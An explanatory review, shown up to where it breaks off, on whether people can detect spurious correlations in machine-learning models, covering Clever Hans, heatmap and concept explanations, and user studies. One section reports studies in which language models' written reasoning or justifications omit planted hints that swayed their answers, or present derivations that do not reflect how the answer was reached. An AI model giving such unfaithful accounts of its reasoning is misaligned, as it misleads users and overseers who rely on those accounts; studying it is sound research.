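# Can Non-Experts Diagnose a Model's Spurious Correlations?

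## What diagnosing a spurious correlation requires

A machine-learning model learns from examples, such as X-ray images labelled with the right diagnosis. Sometimes a feature that has nothing to do with the task accompanies the right answer. For example, if one hospital stamps its X-rays with a tag and also sees more of the sick patients, a model can score well by looking for the tag. Researchers call this kind of link a spurious correlation. Many methods for finding and fixing spurious correlations need a person, at some point, to look at the model's behaviour and recognise that something is wrong. The question of whether people can do this, and what they need to know to do it, is older than machine learning, and the standard historical case is a horse named Clever Hans.

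### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Berlin horse named Hans was famous for his arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, asked him about sums, dates, spelling and the notes in a chord, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a deliberate trick seem unlikely.

That September, thirteen men signed a report on the case, which Pfungst (1911) reprints in *Clever Hans*. The signers included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo, a physiologist and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They had found no trick, thought unintentional signs of any familiar kind were also ruled out, and asked for a serious investigation. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, though the signers had not claimed that. The group had mostly watched, with one member looking at von Osten's head, another at his right hand,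 and so on. In one series of five trials, they had von Osten question Hans about a number that von Osten did not know. Hans did worse, mostly tapping the number back instead of calculating with it. The members excused this because, in two of the trials, the man who supplied the number had told Hans to repeat it.

Pfungst, a co-worker of Stumpf's, ran the experiments that followed in the autumn and varied the conditions systematically. When he showed Hans numbered cards, 98% of 42 answers were right if the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 were right if nobody present knew it. For addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer. Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He was right 89% of the time when he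 could and 6% of the time when he could not.

Hans was watching the questioner's head. People who have just asked a horse a sum lean forward a little to look at its hoof, and when the count reaches the right number, they jerk their heads very slightly upward without noticing. Hans started tapping when the questioner leaned forward and stopped when the head jerked up. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20.

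Publishing the answer helped less than one might expect. Stumpf wrote in his introduction to the book that spectators who knew which movements to look for kept returning to von Osten's courtyard and declaring they could see nothing.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

Machine-learning researchers use the horse's name, among others, for the same fault in models. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list "shortcut learning" and "simplicity bias" beside the "Clever Hans effect", and complain that each community mostly cites its own work. A core feature is relevant to the label (the right answer) and keeps predicting it when conditions change. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not relevant to the task, so the link can fail in use. A model takes a shortcut when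 it relies on a spurious feature instead of core features. For Hans, the core feature was the number on the card, and the spurious feature was the questioner's head.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version in terms of conditional independence. Split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and let y be the label. Their condition then comes to this:

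- In training: P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c)
- In deployment: P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

Here P(y | c) is the probability of the label given c, the core part of the input. Also knowing s changes that probability in training but not in deployment.

A pneumonia detector illustrates both lines. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospital systems apart almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, and it combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. In the training data, the token really does shift the odds that an ambiguous shadow on the lung is pneumonia, so a model that uses it gains accuracy. At a new hospital, the token is absent or goes with a different rate of illness.

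But the formula is narrower than the ordinary use of the word. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape alone determines the label in this data, so location adds no information beyond shape, and the first line of the formula doesn't hold. The network still learned to use location. When the researchers moved the stars and moons around, its performance fell to random guessing.

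So a model can learn a spurious feature it doesn't need. One likely reason is that the feature is easier to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes this mathematically for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual procedure for training networks, which adjusts them a little after each small batch of examples. The true rule is "exactly one of two inputs is on" (XOR), and no single straight line can separate the cases that satisfy it from those that don't. The data also contain a simpler, linear cue, which competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses it.

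A looser condition covers such cases. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies systems that turn an instruction and a camera view into actions. It requires only that an irrelevant visual cue and the task appear together in training and that the system then follows the cue instead of the instruction. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. The definition in words is enough for judging what people can do, and the formula is its most precise case.

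Knowing how a feature will behave in deployment matters more than the choice of formula, because that behavior determines whether the feature is spurious. The training data cannot settle this, so somebody has to supply the knowledge from outside. Geirhos and colleagues note that nothing in the pictures could have shown their own network that the intended rule was shape and not location.

### Why test accuracy misses the fault

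Developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, which copies the spurious correlation into both. Suppose the hospital tag matches the diagnosis in 95 of every 100 images. A model that uses only the tag will score 95% on the test and get the other five images wrong. In the stars-and-moons data, a rule based on shape, a rule based on location and a rule that counts white pixels (moons are smaller) all do well on the ordinary test, so the score can't distinguish them. Delzer and Bender add that the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, often share the correlation too, so this choice may favour the shortcut.

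Tanaka and colleagues give a clear example with a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. On ordinary test problems it reached an R² of 0.85, where R² measures how much of the variation in the outcome the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. The researchers then stretched the numerical scale of the test problems in a way that leaves both algorithms' behaviour, and therefore the right answers, unchanged. The model's R² fell to 0.23. A second model, restricted to features that the stretching cannot affect, scored 0.45 both times, so anyone choosing by the ordinary test alone would have picked the model that fails when the scale changes.

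An investigator can expose the fault by breaking the link, as Pfungst did when he kept the number from the questioner. *When Listening Becomes Easier* pairs task A with cue A and task B with cue B in the training data, then crosses them in the test. It counts how often the system attempts the cued task instead of the instructed one. But someone must already suspect the cue to design a crossed test. Pfungst had only a few senses to check, whereas any pattern in an image's thousands of pixels might be the cue an image model relies on.

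### Planted features and the spurious score

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model relies on, so researchers studying human judges cannot check the judges' answers. Experimenters get around this by planting a feature in the training examples of one label only, then training a model on the full dataset.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. One of their tasks was to estimate bone age from X-rays of the hand, and there they pasted the tag onto the images of children before puberty. Planting a feature does not guarantee that the model uses it, so they also defined a spurious score. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, s for the planted feature, and j for the label that goes with it. Then

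spurious score = P( f(x with s added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

The score is the share of inputs that move to class j when the feature is added, counting only inputs that lack the feature and that the model does not already put in class j. If the model puts 200 untagged X-rays in older age groups, and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" once the tag is added, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any of the planted features and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them, across all classes. Models in between belong to neither group, which makes the two groups clearly different but leaves out partial reliance, which may well be common in practice.

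Like Pfungst's last experiment, the score tests whether the answer follows a cue that the experimenter supplies on purpose, and it has the same limits. It can confirm a suspicion but cannot produce one, because the experimenter must know which feature to add. It also does not show that the feature is spurious, since a good fracture detector would change its answer too if someone painted a convincing fracture onto the image. Experimenters who plant a feature know it is spurious because they made it so, but a person examining a real model has to work that out.

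### The steps of a diagnosis

Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who builds models that detect arthritis in knee X-rays. Someone gives her a finished model that a hospital is about to use. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag.

To fix this, she must first see the tag, either in the images or with the help of a heatmap, a picture that marks the parts of an input that some method rates as influencing the answer. She must then treat the tag as a reason to doubt the model rather than dismiss it as a quirk of the display. She also has to name the feature correctly, because "something in the corner" is too vague to test, and judge that a hospital tag is not a legitimate sign of arthritis. Finally, she must correct the model, for example by removing the tags and retraining it.

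People can succeed at one step and fail at the next, and they need not take the steps in this order. The explorer Schillings, one of Hans's leading defenders, stopped believing the horse could think after trials in which nobody knew the answer, though nobody had yet found the cue Hans was using. A model is harder to correct when nobody has identified the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender compared several methods for repairing image models, and all but one need labels that record whether each image contains the spurious feature. Labeling images by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic tool they tried had trouble with complex features.

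The steps also draw on different knowledge. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task itself, such as radiology or law, and machine-learning expertise is knowledge of how models are trained and how they fail. The engineer has learned to expect that a model will rely on a tag, but she may not know whether a faint mark near the joint is an artefact or a symptom. A radiologist can tell her, but may never have thought that a model would use the tag. Adebayo and colleagues write, "Domain expertise is ultimately required for adjudicating that a signal is spurious." "Non-expert" can therefore mean someone who lacks domain expertise, machine-learning expertise or both, and a finding about one sort of non-expert may not carry over to another. Who counts as a non-expert also depends on the task, since nearly everyone has the domain knowledge to say that grass is not part of a cow.

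A group whose members together have both kinds of knowledge can also fail to make the diagnosis. Among the thirteen men who examined the horse in 1904, the circus manager knew how trainers signal to animals, and Stumpf knew that thoughts produce small involuntary movements. Stumpf later admitted that he had expected any hidden signal to be a sort of whisper. He could not believe that a horse would see a movement that the circus manager had missed.

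### What "reliable" has to mean

Catching a faulty model is not enough to show that a person's judgement is reliable, because someone who distrusts every model will catch all the faulty ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a general tendency to say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory needs two numbers, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines in the standard way. Applied to whole models, the hit rate is the share of models with a shortcut that the person flags as faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of models without a shortcut that the person also flags. An experiment that shows people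 only a faulty model, like the well-known classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate both matter because most models may be sound. If 10 of 100 models have a shortcut, a judge with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 30% will, on average, flag 7 of those 10 models and 27 of the 90 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
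|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| No shortcut | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The judge flags 34 models, and only 7 of them, about 21%, are faulty. A flagged model is still about twice as likely to be faulty as one picked at random, but a team that discarded every flagged model would lose 27 good ones and still ship 3 with a shortcut. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because this judge assesses 70 of 100 models correctly, while a judge who approved everything would get 90 right without finding any of the faulty ones.

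When faults are rare, reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a judge's flags more than catching more faults does. Raising the hit rate from 70% to 100% without changing the false-alarm rate would make 10 of 37 flags correct, or 27%. If the hit rate stayed at 70% but the false-alarm rate fell from 30% to 10%, 7 of 16 flags would be correct, or 44%. The share of models that are faulty matters just as much. If half of the 100 models had a shortcut, the original judge would flag 50 and be right about 35. An experiment with equal numbers of sound and faulty models can therefore make a judge's flags look far more trustworthy than they would be in a workplace where faults are rare.

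## What explanations show and what they leave out

A person judging a model cannot learn much by looking inside it, because it consists of a very large set of numbers. They see its answers and often an explanation that a program computes from the model. If explanations look the same for sound and faulty models, someone who relies on them will flag both equally often. So a judge's reliability depends partly on how the explanation works and which spurious correlations it can reveal.

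### Heatmaps

The simplest heatmap comes from a gradient. Write F(x) for the model's score for one answer, such as "pre-puberty", and xᵢ for the brightness of pixel i. The map colours each pixel according to

|∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ|

which is how strongly the score reacts to a tiny change in that pixel. Adebayo and colleagues tested this map and three relatives of it. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise. Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, fades in the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. Guided Backprop keeps only positive contributions as it works backwards through the network. SHAP, another common method, divides the image into patches and covers them up in many combinations to see how the answer changes.

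Heatmaps show which parts of an image influence a model, but not which property of those parts matters. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. SHAP marked the optic disc, which doctors also examine. Doctors compare the disc's size with that of the cup inside it, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. The researchers also trained a model on cut-outs of the disc. When they made the cut-outs slightly larger for the glaucoma images only, this model separated the two groups perfectly, so it was responding to size. It is unclear whether the model trained on whole photographs also responds to size, and the heatmap can't show this because it would mark the disc either way.

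A change to the whole image is harder still for a heatmap to show, because there is no single location to mark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, darkened half of their animal photographs and brightened half of their vehicle photographs, then trained models to tell animals from vehicles. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The models scored 0.97 on photographs with the same link between brightness and class but 0.64 on photographs without it, which indicates a severe shortcut. Yet for four of the five heatmap methods, the share of importance given to lightness depended on the brightness of the test photograph and hardly at all on how the model had been trained. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave lightness more weight in altered photographs when the model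 had the shortcut, but a viewer would probably miss this because an ordinary heatmap merges the colour channels into one picture.

### Concepts, training examples and altered images

Concept-based explanations score how much a model's output depends on a concept that people can name, such as stripes. In TCAV, the method that Adebayo and colleagues used, a person collects images that contain the concept. A program records the model's internal activity for these images and for others, and finds the direction that best separates the two sets of records. It then calculates how quickly the model's score for a given answer rises as the activity moves in that direction.

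For the bone-age task, the concepts were parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers added the hospital tag to the list, TCAV flagged the models that relied on it and not the sound ones. Without the tag, the scores for the other concepts did not show which models were faulty. TCAV did not detect blur even when the researchers tested for it. Another method, ACE, proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and did not work for stripes or blur.

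A viewer can also look at the training examples that most influenced an answer. The question here is how much the model's error on a test image would change if one training example counted for more. Retraining the model for every example would take far too long, so programs estimate the change with a formula:

influence = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train)

Here ℓ is the model's error on an example, ∇ℓ is how that error changes as the model's weights change, and H describes the curvature of the error over the whole training set. To find the hospital tag this way, the viewer has to pick a test image with a tag and then notice that the top-ranked training images have tags too. One common quality check counts how many of the top-ranked examples belong to the test image's true class. Adebayo and colleagues found that this number went up for faulty models, probably because all the tagged training images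 came from one class. A viewer who trusted the check would have more confidence in the faulty model than in the sound one.

Counterfactual images are versions of an image with small alterations that change the model's answer. Sourget and colleagues describe two recent systems that make them with diffusion models, a type of image generator. In one, a program chooses the area to alter. In the other, the user chooses which area to alter and which to preserve, and describes the edit in words. These images could in principle show a change in blur, size or brightness, which a heatmap cannot. But an edit limited to one area can't reveal a shortcut outside it, and a user who describes the edit in words must already have a feature in mind.

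### Testing heatmaps with a hospital tag

Adebayo and colleagues tested how much heatmaps reveal by comparing maps from models that relied on a planted feature with maps from models that did not. They scored each pair of maps with SSIM, an index of visual similarity, and treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Pairs of unrelated natural images score below 0.005. These comparisons involved no human participants, though the paper also reports a user study.

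They defined three measures:

- The Known Spurious Signal Detection Measure is for a viewer who knows the feature and has an image that contains it. It compares the faulty model's heatmap with an ideal map that marks only the feature, so a high score is good.
- The Cause-for-Concern Measure is for a viewer who has no image with the feature. It compares the heatmaps of a faulty and a sound model on ordinary images. A high score is bad, because the faulty model's map would give the viewer no reason to worry.
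- The False Alarm Measure compares the heatmaps of a faulty and a sound model on images that do contain the feature. A high score is bad here too, because the sound model looks faulty. A variant compares the sound model's heatmap directly with the ideal map.

The results for the tag on the dog-breed task were as follows.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
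|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image: faulty model's map and ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tagged image: sound model's map and ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image: faulty and sound models' maps | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Untagged image: faulty and sound models' maps | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The heatmaps matched the tag at 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty models (top row) and at 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. A viewer shown a faulty model's map would probably spot the tag, so heatmaps seem to work well if only the top row is considered. With the plain gradient, however, the sound models' maps matched the tag better than the faulty models' maps did.

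Heatmaps that mark the tag in sound models as well as faulty ones lead to many false alarms. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 models have a shortcut. If the heatmaps of all 100 mark the tag, a judge who flags every model with a marked tag will catch the 10 faulty ones but also flag the 90 sound ones. Only 10% of the flags will be right, no better than picking models at random. Flagging only the models with the strongest marks would help little on dog breeds, because the average strength of the marks hardly differs between faulty and sound models.

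Dog breeds were the worst case. On the bone-age X-rays, the average similarity between the maps and the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty models and 0.46 to 0.61 for sound ones, so a careful viewer with both maps side by side might notice a difference. These averages don't give a false-alarm rate, because that would require counting right and wrong verdicts.

Heatmaps tended to miss a model's reliance on background blur. For models with this fault, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was only 0.29 to 0.35 on dog breeds and 0.13 to 0.21 on bone age. Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on bone age, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

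### Why the maps of sound models mark the feature

A hospital tag has sharp edges and contrasts with its surroundings, which may be enough to make it stand out in a heatmap. Clark and colleagues tested this idea with a faint watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some models on data in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. They trained others on data in which half of each had it, so that it carried no information about the animal, and others on data without it. Only the models trained on the uneven data learned the shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs.

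The heatmaps barely reflected whether the watermark had been paired with one animal in training. In test images with the watermark, the pixels under it typically received about twice the average importance, regardless of the model's training data. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the relative importance of that area, depending on the heatmap method. Among models that had seen the watermark in training, whether it had been paired with one animal accounted for only 2% to 3%. The heatmaps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the model.

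The maps also did not show the role of the watermark's absence. Because the watermark always sat in the same place, a model could use its absence to predict "cat" as reliably as it used its presence to predict "dog". But in images without the watermark, the maps showed only average importance where it would have been, even when the model had learned the shortcut.

In a well-known success for heatmaps, researchers in 2019 applied a method called LRP to a model that told horses from cars and found that the heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark. They had reason to suspect that the model relied on the watermark, because it was more common in one class. But Clark and colleagues ran LRP with the same settings and found that it also highlighted the watermark for models trained without watermarked images. A heatmap can suggest features to test, but it is weak evidence that the model uses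 them.

### What a trained classifier can read

The measures above compare how alike two maps look. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) used a classifier instead of a human viewer to test whether the maps contain any information about the shortcut, whether or not a person could read it. They took two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image. For each planted feature, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind, labelled as faulty or sound, and then had to sort explanations from the other 60. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, and a score of 0.5 means guessing.

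| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

With 3dshapes heatmaps, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time on images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class that had never appeared with it. Cardozo and colleagues say these maps contain no obvious signal that a person could use, but they did not test this on people.

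They also constructed ideal heatmaps, which mark a planted stripe if the model relies on it and mark the shape otherwise. When an image has no stripe and belongs to an unrelated class, the ideal maps of faulty and sound models are drawn by the same rule, so the classifier could only guess. With real heatmaps for the stripe on dSprites, it reached 69% accuracy on such images. Some of the useful information is therefore in details that a heatmap is not meant to convey, and a viewer who reads the map as intended will ignore them.

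In the bottom row of the dog-breed table, the faulty and sound models' maps already differed on untagged images. Except for Guided Backprop, their similarity was only about 0.4, which is weak on the scale that Adebayo and colleagues use. For all four methods, the maps were less alike without the tag than with it. But the table doesn't compare two sound models, whose maps may also differ because training started from different random weights. The classifier's success on new models is better evidence, since it had to find differences that hold across many models.

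The limit therefore seems to lie partly in how people read the explanations. But the classifier had correctly labelled explanations from 140 models for the same task, with the same planted feature in every faulty one. Nobody has that help when judging a real model. An engineer with a single arthritis model, for example, has no sound version to compare it with. The classifier may also have partly detected which data a model was trained on. Cardozo and colleagues describe training on one dataset with the planted feature and one clean dataset, and Clark and colleagues found that most heatmap methods responded more to whether a model had ever seen the watermark than to whether it had learned to rely on it. A fair test of how well people can read the maps would let them study the same labelled examples and then compare their accuracy with the classifier's.

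A program can also analyze explanations and describe what it finds in terms people understand. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) presents a program that looks for sounds that recur across explanations of a model's answers. In the test, models learned four of five planted spurious features as shortcuts. The program clearly identified three of the four, described the other (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. Four shortcuts is a small sample, but the result suggests that pooling many explanations recovers information a person could miss by looking at them one at a time.

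### Features that specialists cannot see

People would be unable to see some spurious features even if the explanation were perfect. Sourget and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays with a black box and trained models on what was left. The models still detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with an AUROC of at least 0.85, and pneumonia with 0.74. Simple models given only the patient's birth year and sex and the angle of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60. A radiology resident with five years of experience also looked at X-rays in which the lungs were removed, either with a box or along their outline. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in these images, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

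This result comes from one resident and a small set of images, and some signs of disease do appear just outside the lungs. Still, the gap is large, and the heatmaps did not close it. Some marked a pacemaker, which a doctor can recognise and question, but others marked areas near the edge of the image that the model had no apparent reason to use. Sourget and colleagues add that SHAP explains one image at a time, so it may miss a pattern such as the noise typical of a particular scanner.

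A patient's traits can be just as hard to see. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models can predict a patient's race from medical scans, although such images contain no known sign of race that would be obvious to experts. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that models can also predict age, sex and smoking status from photographs of the retina.

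A model that can predict race when trained to do so does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined models trained only to detect disease. They froze everything except the final part of each model and retrained that part to predict age, sex or race. The retrained models could predict these traits, so the information was already present in the disease models. They then compared many versions of the disease models. The more strongly a version encoded age, the more its rate of classifying sick patients as healthy differed between age groups (correlation 0.82). Correlations for other traits and diseases were also positive, for example 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can encode a trait without using it, but the pattern makes it likely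 that many of these models do use it. The heatmap of such a model might mark the ribs or the heart, and a radiologist would have no reason to object.

### A language model's account of its own answer

A language model can explain itself in words, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterwards. These explanations are the easiest kind to read, and they can mention anything, including the absence of a feature. But the model generates them the way it generates any other text, and they may not mention what caused the answer.

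Researchers test whether explanations mention what influenced an answer by planting a cue in the question. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. In three models, the cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, three of the four models in the study credited the expert in 1.8% of cases or fewer, and the other did so in 6.4%. Readers will not find the cue in an explanation that omits it, even if the model drew on the cue to produce that explanation, which Eftekharizadeh notes is possible.

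Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to mention what influenced it, though not reliably. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that write out their reasoning on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, the hint changed the model's answer to the wrong option that the hint favoured. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases, with a range of 40% to 90% between models. The rate was 79% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 36% when the model was told that it had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

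Many users read only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. In a cruder count based on keywords, about 87% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young measured 75% for the same model. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a warning that hint tests can make explanations look less faithful than they are. The omissions appear in enough models and set-ups that they are unlikely to be an artefact of one test, but no single rate applies to language models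 in general.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes mislead readers about how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote a derivation that used the value 0.8 to reach 4. An analysis of the network's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because 4/5 is 0.8. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a small model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time with a cue and 37% of the time without it. With the cue, most of its responses contained no step that substantially affected the answer. A person checking those steps would be checking text that had little to do with the result.

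Training can reduce the omissions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) aims to make a model's reasoning better predict how the model would answer if the question were different. In one example, the model has to judge someone's behaviour, and the user's stated opinion pushes its answer from "yes" to "no". Before the training, the reasoning did not mention the user's opinion. Afterwards, the model still answered "no", but it first gave its reasons for "yes" and wrote that it was deferring to the user, so a reader could see the shortcut.

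## Deciding whether to trust a model

A heatmap or a set of concept scores may contain traces of a shortcut, but a person still has to decide whether to rely on the model. Researchers study this decision by showing people a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and asking whether they trust the model or would recommend it. The best-known experiment had an encouraging result, but the results of several later ones were much less encouraging.

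### Wolves and huskies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labeled a husky, and a husky on snow, which it labeled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations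 and answered the same questions again.

The explanations came from LIME, which the paper introduced. LIME divides a picture into segments, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's answer. It then shows the viewer the segments that influenced the answer most. Three evaluators read the students' replies and decided by majority whether each mentioned the snow or the background.

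| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The classifier did depend on snow. Once the students saw the explanations, nearly all of them named the snow, and the share who trusted the classifier fell from 37% to 11%. The paper concludes that "even non-experts are able to identify these irregularities when explanations are present", but these students had machine-learning expertise. The researchers had chosen them because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations.

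The students never judged a sound model, so the result would have been the same if they had grown more suspicious of any model with each round of questions. Seventeen of the 27 already distrusted the classifier before they saw an explanation. Since no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, some of the change may also come from taking a second look after thinking about how the classifier worked. That could explain a few of the 13 additional students who mentioned the snow, but probably not all of them.

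*LIMEtree* (2020), a later paper on the same kind of explanation, questions whether snow mattered as much in a husky picture as LIME had suggested. LIME hides a segment of snow by filling it with the segment's average colour, which leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the model's output may hardly change. This doubt matters less for the students' verdicts, because the researchers had built their classifier to use snow and had tried it on other photographs.

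The paper's evidence about people without machine-learning expertise comes from text classification. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. One learned from the original posts, which contain giveaways such as author names and header lines, and the other from a version with many of these removed. The first classifier scored higher on the ordinary test, at 94.0% against 88.6%, but lower on new web pages about the two subjects, at 57.3% against 69.0%.

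Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion then saw explanations of both classifiers side by side and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. They chose well with both explanation methods in the experiment, and better with LIME. Distrusting models in general could not help them, because they had to choose one of the two. But someone reviewing a real model rarely has a cleaned-up version to compare it with, and the clues in this experiment were words that anyone could read.

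### Predictions or heatmaps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had 54 people judge a sound model as well as faulty ones. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

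The study had five conditions. Two used a sound model, one with ordinary photographs and the other with photographs of breeds it had not been trained on. For the other three, the researchers trained a model on random labels, reset a model's final layer to random values, or taught a model a shortcut by giving each breed its own background in training, such as canyons for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

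People rejected the random-label model, the reset model and the model given unfamiliar breeds, and their main reason was that the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely mentioned the heatmaps. The paper concludes from this that people rely primarily on predictions, even when shown explanations.

The model with the shortcut was different. Its test photographs had the same kinds of background as its training photographs, so its predictions were probably mostly right and gave people little reason to object. Here most participants said that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Their ratings depended on which heatmap they saw:

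| Heatmap | Sound model: median (mean) | Model with shortcut: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

People rated the sound model about one and a half points or more above the faulty one with the first two heatmaps, but rated the faulty model slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. The study had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell how much the heatmaps helped overall. But the same two models got quite different ratings depending on the heatmap, which suggests that people used the heatmaps when the predictions looked fine.

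Adebayo and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that ratings of the faulty model varied widely, that some people still recommended it, and that participants rejected models with the other faults more firmly. They also warn that people may have relied on the model's predictions because dog breeds are fairly familiar. Someone without medical training could not check a bone-age model's predictions this way.

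Relying on predictions is sensible when they are visibly wrong, but it is a poor way to find a shortcut.

### The effect of a warning

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a larger user study for the 2022 paper with the planted hospital tag. They added a control group that saw only the model's predictions, and tested whether a warning helps. Of the 200 participants, 30 described themselves as machine-learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 50 reported major familiarity with the field, 47 limited familiarity and 52 none. About half had trained a model before.

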